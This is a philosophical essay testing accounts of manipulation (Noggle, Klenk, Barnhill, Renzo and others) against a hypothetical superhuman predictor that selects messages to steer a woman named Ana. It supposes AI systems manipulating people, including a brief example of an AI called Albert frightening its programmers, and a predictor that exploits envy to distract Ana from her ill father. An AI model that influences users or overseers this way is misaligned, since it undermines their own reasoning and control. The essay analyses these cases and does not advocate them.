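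Ludwig Wittgenstein wrote in the *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) that the use of a word is clearly laid down only in normal cases, and that the more abnormal the case, the more we doubt what to say. He added that practices can lose their point when the world changes. Weighing cheese to set its price, for example, would be pointless if lumps of cheese often grew or shrank for no obvious reason.

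Friedrich Waismann developed a related idea, open texture, which Ben-Yami traces to Wittgenstein in *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture*. Suppose you say there is a cat next door, and the animal later grows to a gigantic size or comes back to life after dying. Waismann asks whether it is a cat with extraordinary properties or a new species. According to Shapiro and Roberts (2019), in *Open Texture and Analyticity*, a word has open texture if there could be something for which neither the word's established use nor the facts determine whether the word applies. According to the parity argument, a predictor's influence is such a case for "manipulation".

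Waismann distinguished open texture from vagueness. People can make "tall" less vague by agreeing that it means at least 1.835 metres, but they can't reduce open texture this way. Zeifert's *Rethinking Hart* quotes his explanation that nobody can foresee all the conditions in which a word will be used.

Sometimes a concept causes trouble because an assumption behind it no longer holds. Shapiro and Roberts cite the word "mother", an example from a dictionary by the philosopher Simon Blackburn. The word caused few problems while the woman who produced the egg also carried the foetus and usually brought up the child. When three women share these roles, Blackburn thinks it is fruitless to ask which of them is the real mother.

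The concept of manipulation might have a similar problem. People usually assume that someone who gives them a good reason chose it because it is good, and that the reason might fail to convince them. Both assumptions are false for the searching predictor.

When a concept leaves its normal conditions, there may be no answer to whether it applies, as with the giant cat. But people can sometimes extend the concept in a principled way. Waismann imagined a substance that passed every chemical test for gold but emitted a new kind of radiation, and he thought we could doubt whether it was gold. Many philosophers think instead that "gold" refers to an underlying kind, which chemists now identify by atomic number, so further research could settle the matter. Finally, people may replace the concept. They now speak of biological and gestational mothers, for example, and Hume says that the laws of war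 replace those of justice when nations fight.

The parity argument requires that there be no answer to whether influence between unequals can be manipulation, so its defenders have to show that there is no principled way to extend the concept to such cases. Showing that the cases are unusual isn't enough. If manipulation always affects a person's reasoning in a particular way, that effect could settle whether the new cases count, as atomic number settles whether a metal is gold.

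Even if there is no answer, people may be able to judge more than outcomes. When it became unclear who counted as a child's mother, people could still say who had supplied the egg and who had given birth. Similarly, if nobody can say whether the predictor manipulated Ana, it is still true that the predictor chose its message for the effect on her. Anyone who discovered this fact about its method might object to it without using the word "manipulation". Premise 5 is about what people can judge when they can't judge the method, but they don't need a verdict on manipulation to judge the method.

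### Claims that don't depend on strength

The chief objection to Hume is that weak people have claims of justice too. Martha Nussbaum has developed it mainly against John Rawls, the most influential modern social contract theorist. As Nussbaum (2005) explains, Rawls follows Hume in imagining that the parties to the contract are roughly equal in power and resources, so that none can dominate the others. Nussbaum (2003) argues in *Beyond the Social Contract* that this assumption fails people with severe mental disabilities. In her view, their claim to support rests on the dignity of human need, whether or not anyone else gains from cooperating with them.

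She illustrates the difference with American schools. In 1892 the highest court in Massachusetts allowed the public schools in Cambridge to exclude a boy with a mental disability. In 1972 a federal court in Washington held that a shortage of money could not excuse the city for denying such children a suitable education, and in 1975 Congress gave many of them an enforceable right to that education. The schools could have met Hume's duty of gentle treatment without teaching these children anything.

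A follower of Hume might reply that the children were not as helpless as his imaginary creatures, because they had parents and advocates who could cause trouble for the schools. That helps explain how they won, but not why they were entitled to win, since a child with nobody to speak for her would have been entitled to the same education.

Part of this objection also applies to manipulation. Most people would think it at least as bad to trick someone with dementia as to trick a sharp lawyer, even though the lawyer is far better able to resist or retaliate. So Nussbaum would have a good reply to anyone who argued that humans are too weak, compared with a predictor, to have any claim against being manipulated by it.

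The parity argument is compatible with people having a claim against being manipulated. Its conclusion is that there isn't always an answer to whether the predictor has violated that claim. The school cases are less helpful here, because anyone could see whether a child was in a classroom, and the dispute was about whether she had a right to be there. In Ana's case, everyone agrees that she has the claim, and the dispute is about whether the searching predictor manipulated her.

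Nussbaum's approach suggests where to look for an answer. She grounds the claims of justice in something that weaker people also have, so she can extend justice to them on principle. The norm against manipulation may protect Ana's ability to judge reasons for herself, which she has whether her friend or a predictor is writing to her. If we can define manipulation by what happens to that ability, the concept doesn't presuppose rough equals. If the definition has to mention what the influencer knows or intends, a large enough gap between the two minds could still matter.

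## Accounts whose verdicts depend on the influencer's mind and abilities

Many philosophers define manipulation partly by what the influencer believes, wants or is able to do. On these influencer-dependent accounts, two people could send the same message with the same effect, and only one might be manipulating the target. If the concept of manipulation presupposes that influencer and target are rough cognitive equals, we should expect some of these definitions to refer to the influencer's abilities.

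Ana's three advisers are a good test because they all tell her the same true fact about the job abroad, with the same effect, and differ only in what they foresee and why they choose that fact.

### Leading someone away from what one thinks ideal

Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, starts from eight different cases. A swindler pretends to be a police officer, for example, and a grown man sulks until his friend gives in. In another case, B. F. Skinner's students supposedly conditioned him to lecture from the hallway by paying attention only when he stepped towards the door. Noggle holds that in every case someone tries to lead another person astray. He pictures the manipulator as adjusting three psychological levers: belief, desire and emotion. Each has an ideal setting. Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to the relevant ones. Desires should fit a person's own view of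 what she has most reason to do. Emotions should rest on true beliefs and draw attention to what matters most. Manipulating someone means trying to move her levers away from these settings.

A person can manipulate someone with true statements. In one example, Jack and Jill are discussing whose family to visit for the holidays. Jill is worried about layoffs at work, and Jack reminds her of them so that she will be too anxious to resist him. He makes an irrelevant fact prominent in her mind without lying to her.

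People disagree about which facts are relevant and which emotions are appropriate, so Noggle has to say whose ideals count. According to Werner's reconstruction in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* (2024), Noggle chooses the influencer's own ideals for the target because the alternatives have problems. There may be no objective standard for emotions, and if the target's ideals counted, an influencer who didn't know them could never tell whether he was manipulating her. Lying is similar, since a liar says what he himself believes to be false.

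On this account, neither the friend nor the foreseeing predictor manipulates Ana, because both think they are drawing her attention to the fact that matters most. The verdict on the searching predictor depends on which fact it thinks matters most, which the example doesn't specify. If it agrees with the other two, it isn't leading her astray by its own standards, even though it would have sent her flattery if flattery had worked better. But if it thinks her father's illness should weigh more with her and sends the message to keep her mind off him, it manipulates her, even though the message and its effect are the same.

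It follows that a superhuman predictor would never manipulate people if it only moved them towards the beliefs, desires and emotions that it considered ideal for them, whatever methods it used and however wrong its ideals were. For example, if Albert, the AI that frightened its programmers with phrases from horror films, thought that their fear was proportionate to the danger, those phrases would not be manipulative.

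Noggle accepts this kind of consequence for humans. He says that a racist who stirs up racial fears may not be acting manipulatively if he sincerely thinks that people ought to have such fears. Werner describes a case where this verdict is harder to accept. A racist school principal talks condescendingly to a student from an oppressed group because he thinks she ought to be afraid of his own group. In a second version, he also wants his tone to stop her from thinking clearly, since he believes that submission is the right state for her. He is aligning her with his ideal for her, so on Noggle's account he isn't manipulating her.

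Werner then imagines Egon, who cares only about satisfying his own desires and believes that other people are in their ideal state when they serve him. Egon lies, threatens and plays on people's feelings, but as long as he is pursuing his own interests, he never leads anyone away from what he takes to be ideal for them. So on this account, the more self-centred someone's view of others is, the less often he manipulates them. That seems backwards, since we usually expect self-centred people to be more manipulative.

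The account also counts some acts that seem innocent as manipulation. Egon sometimes gives in to a flash of sympathy and treats someone kindly, while believing that this is bad for her. The principal may help his student out of professional habit, although he thinks she should stay uneducated. Werner considers these cases his strongest evidence against the account. A defender could reply that manipulation requires trying to lead someone astray, whereas Egon only foresees that his kindness will do so. This reply doesn't help with the principal's deliberate attempt to stop the student from thinking.

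Another of Werner's objections matters more for predictors. He asks how an influencer can avoid manipulating people. She has to consult her own ideals, but they have to be ideals for the other person, whose needs and values may differ from hers. If she only imagines herself in his place, she may learn little about what is good for him, but taking on all his values would mean no longer using her own ideals. A superhuman predictor could reconstruct Ana's values almost perfectly. But if it had to judge its messages by those values, the account would depend on Ana's ideals instead of the predictor's, and the predictor's sincerity would no longer clear it of manipulation.

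Noggle later suggested using the influencer's ideals to decide whether a person is guilty of manipulation, and objective standards to decide questions of public policy. Werner replies that nothing would connect these two uses of "manipulation". A regulator might find that a predictor was manipulating millions of people even though an ethicist found that it was not manipulating any of them.

### Offering reasons one doesn't accept

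Claudia Mills's definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry quotes, is narrower. It says that a manipulator offers bad reasons disguised as good ones, or faulty arguments disguised as sound ones, and knows they are bad. Under this definition, an astrologer who sincerely tells Ana that the stars favour a move abroad isn't manipulating her, but a predictor that knows astrology is worthless would be manipulating her if it sent her the same horoscope.

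None of the three advisers offers Ana a reason that he or it thinks bad, assuming the searching predictor recognises that the work she trained for is a good reason to go, so none of them meets Mills's definition. But Mills also says that a manipulator is interested in reasons as "causal levers" and not as justifications, which describes the searching predictor. Her account of the manipulator's attitude therefore fits more cases than her definition does.

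The verdict can depend on how much more the predictor knows than Ana. A predictor that understood economics far better than any human might find a flaw in every argument about the job market that Ana could follow. If it presented such an argument as sound, it would be manipulating her by Mills's definition, while a friend who believed the same argument would not. The predictor could avoid this by telling her that it was simplifying, because then it wouldn't be disguising the flaw. So superior knowledge makes it harder to offer a bad argument innocently, but the definition still applies.

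Keith Dowding sets out ideal conditions for persuasion in a deliberative democracy, in which citizens settle questions by exchanging reasons. Under these conditions, a persuader must not appeal to reasons he doesn't accept or emotions he doesn't share. Dowding doesn't define manipulation directly, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry infers from these conditions the view that manipulation appeals to what the manipulator considers bad reasons or inappropriate emotions.

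The two formulations give different verdicts on an influencer that has no emotions. Such a predictor might correctly judge that Ana's excitement about the new job is appropriate, but it couldn't share that excitement. Taken literally, Dowding's condition would never allow it to appeal to her excitement, while a friend could do so freely. This restriction doesn't depend on how well the predictor predicts her. The message in the example gives Ana a reason and needn't appeal to her emotions, so all three advisers satisfy Dowding's conditions if they accept that reason.

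### Not caring whether the target sees reasons

Klenk, in *Interpersonal Manipulation*, argues that manipulators seldom aim at the faults Noggle describes. In one of his cases, Mark, a terrible cook, tells his wife Carola that he will hurt himself if she doesn't eat his food. He wants her to eat, and he isn't obviously trying to corrupt any of her beliefs, desires or emotions. In another, a politician who doesn't care about the environment gives voters good arguments for protecting it because she has noticed that they do care. The voters respond reasonably and elect her.

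Klenk thinks that Mark and the politician are both manipulating people, since each chose a method because it would work, not because it would show the target her reasons. His proposed test is whether the influencer would have chosen a different method if this one had not revealed reasons. The friend and the foreseeing predictor would have, so they pass. The searching predictor would have sent Ana praise for her courage if that had worked better, so it fails.

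This test has trouble with a target who responds only to reasons. Klenk imagines that someone can influence Mr Spock, the logical character from *Star Trek*, only by sending him written proofs. Every proof reveals reasons, so by this test nobody could manipulate him, which Klenk finds implausible. He therefore adds a second condition, that the method the influencer chose would have revealed reasons. But someone who can only send proofs satisfies that condition too, so adding it doesn't seem to help.

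A later version avoids the problem. *Rethinking Manipulation* (Klenk 2024) defines manipulation as influence that aims at some effect through means the influencer didn't choose in order to reveal reasons. On this definition, someone who sends Mr Spock proofs only because nothing else works on him is manipulating him. So is the searching predictor in Ana's case, even if she would only accept a job for good reasons.

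Relative ability plays no role in this definition. A clumsy salesman can be as indifferent to his customers' reasons as the searching predictor is to Ana's, and a superhuman predictor could choose every message to help her see her reasons. If Klenk is right, premise 2 of the parity argument is false, because when the markers fail, people can still ask why the influencer chose its message, and the answer determines whether it is manipulating anyone.

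The answer is less clear when the influencer has mixed purposes. Suppose 10,000 of the million messages would give Ana a genuine reason, and 300 of those would make her accept. A filtering predictor discards all messages except those 10,000, then sends one of the 300. It would have sent something else if its message had not revealed a reason, so it passes Klenk's original test. But it also discards every good reason that would have led her to stay. Whether the aim of revealing reasons explains its choice depends on which stage of the selection one considers.

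The definition may also cover too much. Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, mentions someone who smiles at a clerk to get better service. He uses the example against definitions of manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, but it is also a problem for Klenk, because the customer smiles for the effect and not to reveal a reason. Klenk could answer that this is harmless manipulation, since he already thinks that lovers and bantering friends can manipulate each other legitimately and that parents often manipulate young children without doing wrong. That answer is consistent, but it stretches "manipulation" well beyond its usual critical sense.

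### Manipulativeness as a vice

Marcia Baron focuses more on what makes a person manipulative than on defining a manipulative act. She treats manipulativeness as a vice in Aristotle's sense, an excess whose opposite is a deficiency. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, the excess concerns how much people try to influence others, and how, when, whom and for what ends. Someone at the opposite extreme won't offer helpful advice, or lets a drunk guest drive home.

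Werner quotes Baron's view that the vice of manipulativeness involves arrogance. A manipulative person assumes that other people's decisions are hers to make. If she manipulates them for their own good, she also presumes to know their needs, priorities and weaknesses better than they do.

A superhuman predictor may know Ana's weaknesses better than she does, so that belief would not be presumptuous. The other part of the arrogance is unaffected, because the decision is still Ana's even if the predictor knows what she will decide. The foreseeing predictor respects this, since it would have given her the same reason if it had expected her to refuse. The searching predictor has decided that she will accept and is looking for a way to bring that about. Baron would therefore have good grounds for calling the searching predictor manipulative, although a single message may not be enough to show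 a vice.

But someone can influence people excessively without manipulating them. The encyclopedia entry describes, for example, a person who keeps offering rational arguments to someone who has said she doesn't want them. A predictor that sent Ana a thousand honest arguments a day would be intrusive in the same way. Baron's account helps explain what is wrong with the attitudes behind manipulation, but it doesn't determine which influences count as manipulation.

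### Influencers without intentions

The accounts so far assume an influencer with beliefs, aims or a character, but a predictor might have none of these. On Noggle's account, manipulators lead people away from what the manipulators themselves think is ideal for them. Werner discusses Anne Barnhill's example of Maria, an extreme narcissist who has no opinion about what is ideal for other people and so can't manipulate them in this sense. A machine with no opinions about its users would be in the same position.

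Manipulation may not require conscious intention, even in humans. In an example by Kate Manne, Joan gives extravagant gifts to relatives who she thinks show her too little attention. The gifts seem to be a manipulative attempt to make them feel guilty, although Joan isn't aware of wanting that. Baron agrees that manipulators can be unaware of their intentions. She thinks wanting to get one's way and being reckless about the means can be enough. But a machine may have no motives at all, not even the unconscious kind that Joan may have.

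One response is to drop intention from the definition. *Can Machines Manipulate Us?*, a blog post by Pepp and co-authors, raises a problem for this. Another person causes Daniel to feel an overwhelming desire to get drunk and relive the excitement of a former relationship. The desire bypasses his rational decision-making, but the other person hasn't manipulated him. A definition that ignores intention therefore needs another way to distinguish Daniel's case from an algorithm that keeps people scrolling. Pepp and co-authors are optimistic that they can find one, and they develop an intention-free view in a longer paper.

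Klenk proposes function as the missing element. Some websites make it hard to cancel a subscription, and their design has the function of locking users in, whatever any individual designer intended. YouTube's "watch next" algorithm has the function of keeping people watching, not of showing them reasons to watch. By this standard, it manipulates them without intending to. Daniel's case is different if the effect on him served no function. Klenk admits that the approach could classify too many generative AI systems as manipulative.

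His *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* separates manipulative behaviour from manipulated behaviour, and counts the target's behaviour as manipulated when an injustice explains it in the right way. Since technology can enable injustice, it can be involved in manipulating people without having a mind.

Other philosophers still hold that manipulation requires intention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry reports that Sven Nyholm speaks only of "manipulation-like" influences by technology. It also mentions the option of holding designers responsible when they take too little care to prevent their systems from influencing people manipulatively.

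The searching predictor selects messages by whether they make Ana accept, so on Klenk's functional account it manipulates her even if it has no beliefs or wishes. Noggle's and Mills's accounts both require the influencer to have certain beliefs, so on those accounts a predictor without beliefs can't manipulate her. The same disagreement would arise over a very simple algorithm that was far less capable than its users.

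### Influence the target could not easily notice

Relative ability matters more directly in *Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum 2019), which calls manipulation hidden influence. On its account, an influence is hidden if the target isn't consciously aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it. Whether she could easily notice it depends on how her abilities compare with those of the person trying to hide it. A conjuror's assistant, for example, may spot a trick that fools everyone in the audience.

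Ana knows that she has received a message and that it gives her a reason. If the searching predictor admits that it wants her to accept, she knows that too. But she may not know that the predictor forecast her reaction to a million messages, or which features of her mind make this one work. So the verdict depends on how much of the process she has to be aware of.

Alan Ware's earlier version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry also reports, is more demanding. He calls an influence covert if the target lacks knowledge or understanding of how it affects her. Read literally, this would make even the friend's influence covert, because hardly anyone fully understands why a good argument convinces her. A defender could say that an influence is covert only if the influencer uses an understanding of the target that the target herself lacks. Every message that a superhuman predictor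 selected with its forecasts would then count as manipulation, even if the predictor was benevolent and used its forecasts only to find the explanation Ana would understand best.

Alan Strudler suggests that an influence is manipulative if it works only because the target is unaware of how it works. We can test for this by asking whether the message would still move Ana if she knew why the predictor had sent it. The test is useful against an ordinary salesman, whose tricks may fail once the customer understands them. But a predictor searching a million messages could look for ones that would still succeed after full disclosure. If it found 50, it could tell Ana everything about its search and still be certain that she would accept.

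*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, by the same three writers as *Online Manipulation*, adds the condition that a manipulative influencer targets and exploits weaknesses in how people make decisions. The searching predictor can then hide its search from Ana without manipulating her, unless responding to a good reason counts as a weakness.

Radim Belohrad and Gregory Whitfield hold instead that a manipulator conceals his intentions. Belohrad says that a manipulator always projects intentions that differ from his real ones. Whitfield requires that the manipulator's methods make his intentions deniable. A searching predictor that openly told Ana what it wanted and why it had chosen the message would not be manipulating her under either definition, however much its cognitive abilities exceeded hers.

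### Weakness and resistance

Joel Rudinow, one of the first philosophers to write about manipulation, defined it as influence by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness. He first listed pressure separately, but concluded that it is manipulative only when the influencer directs it at a weakness that he thinks will leave the target unable to resist. The influencer only has to believe the weakness exists, so he can attempt manipulation even if he misjudges the target.

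In one of Rudinow's examples, a man who wants a bed in a psychiatric ward fools a police officer into thinking that he is suicidal. The psychiatrist isn't fooled, but hospital rules force her to admit him at the officer's request. He has manipulated both of them, although only the officer has a false belief. Noggle prefers to call what happens to the psychiatrist "maneuvering", and compares it to herding cattle as opposed to riding a horse. A predictor could also steer Ana indirectly, for example by sending her manager messages that lead him to offer her duller work. Premise 3 of the parity argument doesn't cover such tactics, because it concerns only messages to the target.

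Whether the searching predictor plays on a weakness in Ana depends on what a weakness is. A goalkeeper's habit of always diving left on penalties is a weakness only if the penalty taker knows about it. If, similarly, any response that an influencer can foresee and use is a weakness, everyone has many weaknesses when facing a superhuman predictor. Any message it selects for its effect would then be manipulation, even a sound argument. The foreseeing predictor would still not be manipulating Ana, because it doesn't choose its message based on her response.

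But a person's readiness to accept good reasons isn't usually a weakness, even if it makes her predictable. A mathematician who can't resist a valid proof isn't vulnerable in the way someone who can't resist flattery is. If a weakness has to be a fault in someone's judgment or will, the searching predictor isn't exploiting one when it gives Ana the fact about her work. We would then need an account of good reasoning to tell which of her dispositions are faults, and the influencer's ability would no longer determine the verdict.

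Pressure accounts also depend on how well the target can resist. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King place some manipulation between rational persuasion, which exerts no pressure, and coercion, which is overwhelmingly hard to resist. In their example, a doctor makes clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced he needs it, but agrees so as to stay on good terms with the doctor. He could have refused, though it would have been awkward. Joel Feinberg describes a similar spectrum of force. Most of these writers think only that some manipulation is pressure, so an influence without pressure could still be manipulative for another reason.

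None of Ana's advisers would make her worse off for refusing, so none of them pressures her in the ordinary sense. A defender of the parity argument might answer that she can't resist a predictor that has discarded every message she would refuse, but being certain to do something is different from being unable to resist it. A loving father is certain to refuse a stranger's offer of a penny for his daughter, even though nobody pressures him.

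If resistance were only a matter of probability, the results would be strange. Ana reads the same words and thinks the same thoughts whether the message comes from the friend or the searching predictor, so she is equally certain to accept it. The friend would therefore be putting as much pressure on her as the predictor does. And because the scale runs from persuasion through manipulation to coercion, a message that was certain to succeed would be coercive instead of manipulative.

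One could measure how well Ana can resist the influencer across all the messages it might have sent. The friend would have given her the best reason and accepted the result, so the friend could have failed. The searching predictor would have tried another message if this fact had left her unmoved, so it could have failed only if none of its million messages worked. This measure distinguishes the two and makes relative ability important. But it measures the influencer's power over Ana, whereas the writers on pressure were concerned with how hard a particular influence makes it for someone to refuse.

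Michael Kligman and Charles Culver hold that influence becomes manipulative when the influencer stops trying in good faith to convince someone and instead tries to engineer her agreement by deliberately putting pressure on what he takes to be manipulable features of her motivation. The searching predictor certainly engineers agreement, but it is as doubtful as before whether it also applies pressure.

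### A concept without a sharp boundary

Shlomo Cohen denies that manipulation has a strict definition. He treats it as a cluster concept, so an influence can resemble the clearest examples more or less closely. The metaphor of operating someone like a mechanism unites the cluster. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry lists the features that make the metaphor apt, none of which is necessary: the influencer intends to treat the target as a mechanism, gets into her head, exploits her psychological vulnerabilities, is not transparent, affects her in unwanted ways, and departs from what people would expect in the situation.

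Superior ability matters here because a superhuman predictor can get into people's heads more thoroughly than any human can, but it is only one of several relevant features. The foreseeing and searching predictors know Ana's mind equally well, but only the searching predictor uses that knowledge to operate her like a mechanism. But it exploits no obvious vulnerability, and the job turns out well for her. It could be open about its search or conceal it. Its behaviour would be unexpected today, but might not be if everyone received advice from such systems.

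Cohen's account gives no formula for adding up these features, so the searching predictor's message to Ana is probably a borderline case. This supports the parity argument's weaker conclusion, that it is indeterminate whether some of a predictor's messages are manipulative, but not the stronger claim that the concept of manipulation loses its meaning. If the predictor exploited Ana's fear of failure, lied about its search and left her worse off, its message would have nearly all the features on the list and would be a very clear case of manipulation.

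### Which accounts make parity matter

The table shows what each account implies, assuming that all three advisers think the fact about Ana's work is a good and relevant reason for her to go. The last column covers a superhuman predictor that uses its forecasts to choose messages.

| Account | Property of the influencer | Friend | Foreseeing predictor | Searching predictor | Predictors that select messages |
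|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noggle (1996) | Beliefs about what is ideal for the target | No | No | No | Never manipulative if sincere |
| Mills | Beliefs about whether its reasons are good | No | No | No | Depends on the reasons |
| Dowding | Acceptance of its reasons and sharing of emotions | No | No | No | Depends on the appeal |
| Klenk (2024) | Care about revealing reasons, or a function of doing so | No | No | Yes | Depends on why it selected the message |
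| Baron | Character, especially arrogance about others' decisions | No | No | Probably | Unclear |
| Susser and colleagues | Ability to keep the influence hidden | No | No | Unclear | Unclear; always on a broad reading of Ware's version |
| Rudinow | Use of a supposed weakness | No | No | No, if a weakness is a fault | Always, if any usable response is a weakness |
| Pressure accounts | Ability to make refusal difficult | No | No | No | Only if it applies pressure |
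| Cohen | Several features, including getting into the target's head | No | Probably not | Borderline | Often unclear |

Under premise 1, method markers such as openness and easy refusal stand in for the target's control over her own mind. The accounts of hidden influence, weakness and pressure give this premise its best support. If manipulation is hidden, openness matters because it lets the target notice the influence and decide what to do about it. If manipulation defeats resistance, easy refusal matters because it leaves the decision with her.

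The accounts based on beliefs, aims or character suggest a different explanation of the markers. For Noggle and Mills, giving reasons openly is evidence that the influencer believes in them. For Klenk, it is evidence that the influencer wants the target to see them. This evidence is misleading when a liar openly gives bad reasons, and also when a searching predictor gives good reasons only because of their effect. The definitions still apply in both cases.

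So the accounts that best support premise 1 don't readily lead to the parity argument's conclusion. On their broadest readings, they give the definite answer that a predictor manipulates people whenever it selects messages by their effects. On their narrower readings, it manipulates them only when it hides something relevant, exploits a fault or makes refusal difficult. Cohen's account leaves some cases without an answer, but these include cases between humans of equal ability, such as the customer who smiles at the clerk.

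## Accounts built on the target's own reasoning

Target-centred accounts define manipulation by what the influence does to the target's responsiveness to reasons, which is her capacity to notice considerations relevant to a question and to believe or choose accordingly. On these accounts, an influencer's ability affects how often he succeeds in manipulating people, but not what counts as manipulation. An expert locksmith could burgle far more houses than a clumsy teenager, but burglary is the same crime for both. If manipulation is like this, premise 2 of the parity argument is false, because people can still ask what a message did to the target's reasoning when the method markers fail.

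### A true fact that crowds out a weightier one

Ana's three advisers sent her a true and relevant message, which was that the team abroad does the work she trained for and the team here never will. Now suppose that Ana's father is seriously ill and that, if asked, she would say being near him this year matters more to her than any job. The searching predictor forecasts that the fact about her work will no longer persuade her to go. It finds another true sentence that will: "Clara starts there on Monday." At university, Clara won a prize that Ana badly wanted. Ana spends the evening thinking about Clara, never thinks about her father, and accepts the job before bed.

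A bystander who checked for method markers might find nothing wrong. The message is true, and it is somewhat relevant to the decision, since Ana would be working with Clara. The predictor can admit that it wants Ana to accept, and nothing stops her from refusing. But the message is still objectionable because it distracted Ana with something less important and kept her from thinking of a reason to stay that was stronger by her own standards. She would have acted on that reason if she had thought of it.

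This objection doesn't depend on the predictor's ability. If Ana's cousin had sent her the same sentence to make her forget her father, the objection would apply to him too. If the cousin found a sentence that works once in a hundred attempts and the predictor found one every time, the predictor would manipulate a hundred people for every one the cousin did, but it would manipulate each of them in the same way he did.

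### What counts as damage to someone's reasoning

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, gives the simplest version. Unlike coercion, manipulation leaves a person's options alone and instead "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals". Ana can still stay or go after reading about Clara, but she now decides in a way that leaves out what she cares about most. The fact about her work didn't pervert her reasoning, because it gave her something relevant to weigh.

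Raz's remark is purely target-centred because it doesn't mention the influencer's beliefs, aims or abilities, but it doesn't explain what an unperverted way of deciding would be. *Defining Manipulation* (2025) describes manipulation as influence that does not respect the victim's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice. "Respect" could refer to what happens to the capacity or to the influencer's attitude towards it. If it refers to the attitude, the searching predictor might fail to respect Ana even when it sends her a good reason.

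Jason Hanna gives a more specific account, on which manipulation, or at least some kinds of it, is the intentional use of nonrational means that make the target's deliberation worse. The message about Clara certainly makes Ana's deliberation worse, but it is less clearly a nonrational means, because a rational persuader would also use a true sentence. If "means" refers only to the sentence, a predictor that sent only facts would never meet Hanna's definition. It makes more sense for "means" to include how the sentence works, which here is through envy and distraction. The fact about her work doesn't rely on either of these or make her deliberation worse, so sending it isn't manipulation on either reading.

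Moti Gorin describes manipulation as a process of influence that deliberately fails to track reasons, and adds that it need not bypass or subvert the target's rationality. Roughly, a process tracks someone's reasons if it would have pushed her in another direction had her reasons been different. Neither the search that produced the message about Clara nor the one that turned up the fact about Ana's work does this, since the predictor was trying to get Ana to go whether or not her father was ill. So by Gorin's definition, the predictor may be manipulating Ana even when it gives her an excellent reason and she weighs it correctly. His account is closer to Klenk's, which depends on why the influencer chose its message, than to Raz's.

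On Massimo Renzo's account, manipulation damages the target's reasoning but also makes use of it. Renzo (2021), in *Manipulation and liability to defensive harm*, points out that you can stop someone from acting on her reasons by intoxicating her or hitting her on the head, and that neither is manipulation. A manipulator needs his victim to deliberate. Tom Sawyer's friends decide for themselves to spend the afternoon painting Aunt Polly's fence, but they do so because Tom has pretended to enjoy the work. In a 2025 paper, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry quotes, Renzo defines manipulation as intentionally exploiting people's capacity to exercise their practical agency (roughly, to decide what to do in the light of reasons) to undermine their efforts to respond adequately to those reasons.

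The message about Clara fits this description because Ana deliberates that evening, and her deliberation leads her away from her father. The fact about her work doesn't fit because she responds to it as she should.

On Renzo's view, people can also fall short by doing what they have reason to do for the wrong reason. In one of his examples, an employee supports an anti-discrimination policy only because a colleague persuades them that it will impress the boss. Cases like this separate his account from outcome-based evaluation. If Ana's father were well and the job were right for her, but the predictor still got her to take it by mentioning Clara, she would be making the right choice out of envy. Renzo could say that the predictor had manipulated her, even though she would be just as well off as if she had taken the job for the work itself.

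### Barnhill's clause about self-interest

Barnhill, in *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*, builds her definition by comparing pairs of similar cases. In one pair, a homeowner bakes cookies before an open house so the smell will make buyers keener, and a bakery puts fresh cookies in an open window to attract customers. The smell affects both groups in much the same way, but Barnhill thinks only the homeowner is manipulating people, because the smell is a good enough reason to buy cookies but a poor reason to buy a house.

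She treats guilt similarly. A father thinks his daughter's holiday in Brazil is too expensive and gets her to cancel it by repeating that her parents will be sick with fear. He manipulates her because he makes her feel guiltier than he thinks she should. If she had embezzled money and he made her feel guilty about that, he wouldn't be manipulating her, since the guilt would be appropriate. Both pairs of cases suggest that whether using a psychological mechanism is manipulative depends on whether the target's response suits the situation.

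Noggle's idea is that manipulation moves people away from ideals for belief, desire and emotion. Barnhill found it too broad. She imagines the political adviser Karl Rove telling President George W. Bush that decisions that look tough, such as invading Iraq, will help him get re-elected. Invading for that reason falls far short of any ideal, but she thinks Rove is only informing and advising him. If Vice President Dick Cheney got the same decision by flattering Bush's self-image as a tough cowboy, that would be manipulation. She concludes that manipulation makes people fall short of ideals in ways that typically aren't in their self-interest, or probably aren't in the present context. The result can still be good for the target. A nurse who flirts with a stubborn heart patient until he takes his medicine is manipulating him, even if the medicine saves his life.

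The fact about Ana's work passes this test, because it doesn't make her fall short of any ideal. Whether the message about Clara passes depends on the kind of rivalry it stirs up. Barnhill thinks that stoking someone's competitive malice towards an opponent is manipulative if the malice is a hot emotion that the person can't fully control, since such emotions usually serve people badly. She is much less inclined to say so if it is cold, controlled and generally useful to the person. Now suppose that Ana's rivalry with Clara is cold, and that she ought to stay for her father's sake, although going would be better for her. A predictor that used the rivalry to make her forget him would be making her more self-interested than is right, as Rove did with Bush, so by Barnhill's definition it wouldn't be manipulating her.

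This verdict is much harder to accept than the one about Rove. Rove gives Bush a bad reason for invading a country but doesn't stop him from thinking about the people who will die. The message about Clara works by keeping Ana from thinking about her father. Her losing sight of a weightier reason seems to be what matters, whether or not that reason was self-interested.

Barnhill also restates her definition in terms of weaknesses, and allows that a useful disposition can become a weakness in a particular context. In one example, a politician overloads her audience with acronyms and unfamiliar programmes, then shows them a simple, alarming chart. Being quick to make sense of information normally helps people, but here it leads them to accept a biased picture. A superhuman predictor could probably turn many more of Ana's good habits into contextual weaknesses than a politician could. By this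 definition, though, it would be manipulating her only when one of those habits led her to fall short.

### Definitions that also require an intention

Several of these accounts are mixed, with a condition on the influencer as well as on the target. Hanna requires the influencer to use nonrational means intentionally, but apparently not to intend the harm to the target's deliberation. So an adviser who tells people horror stories because he believes the stories help them think could be manipulating them. Gorin requires that the failure to track reasons be deliberate. Renzo requires the most, since his manipulator must interfere with the target's efforts in order to make her fall short.

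Barnhill's account changed between her workshop draft and the definition she published in 2014. In the draft, which contains the examples of the cookies and the presidents, manipulation is intentional and the relevant ideals are the manipulator's own, so the account is partly influencer-dependent. The 2014 definition, as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, contains neither condition. Under that definition, the racist school principal who sincerely thinks his student ought to fear him may well be manipulating her, because her fear falls short of the ideal whatever he believes.

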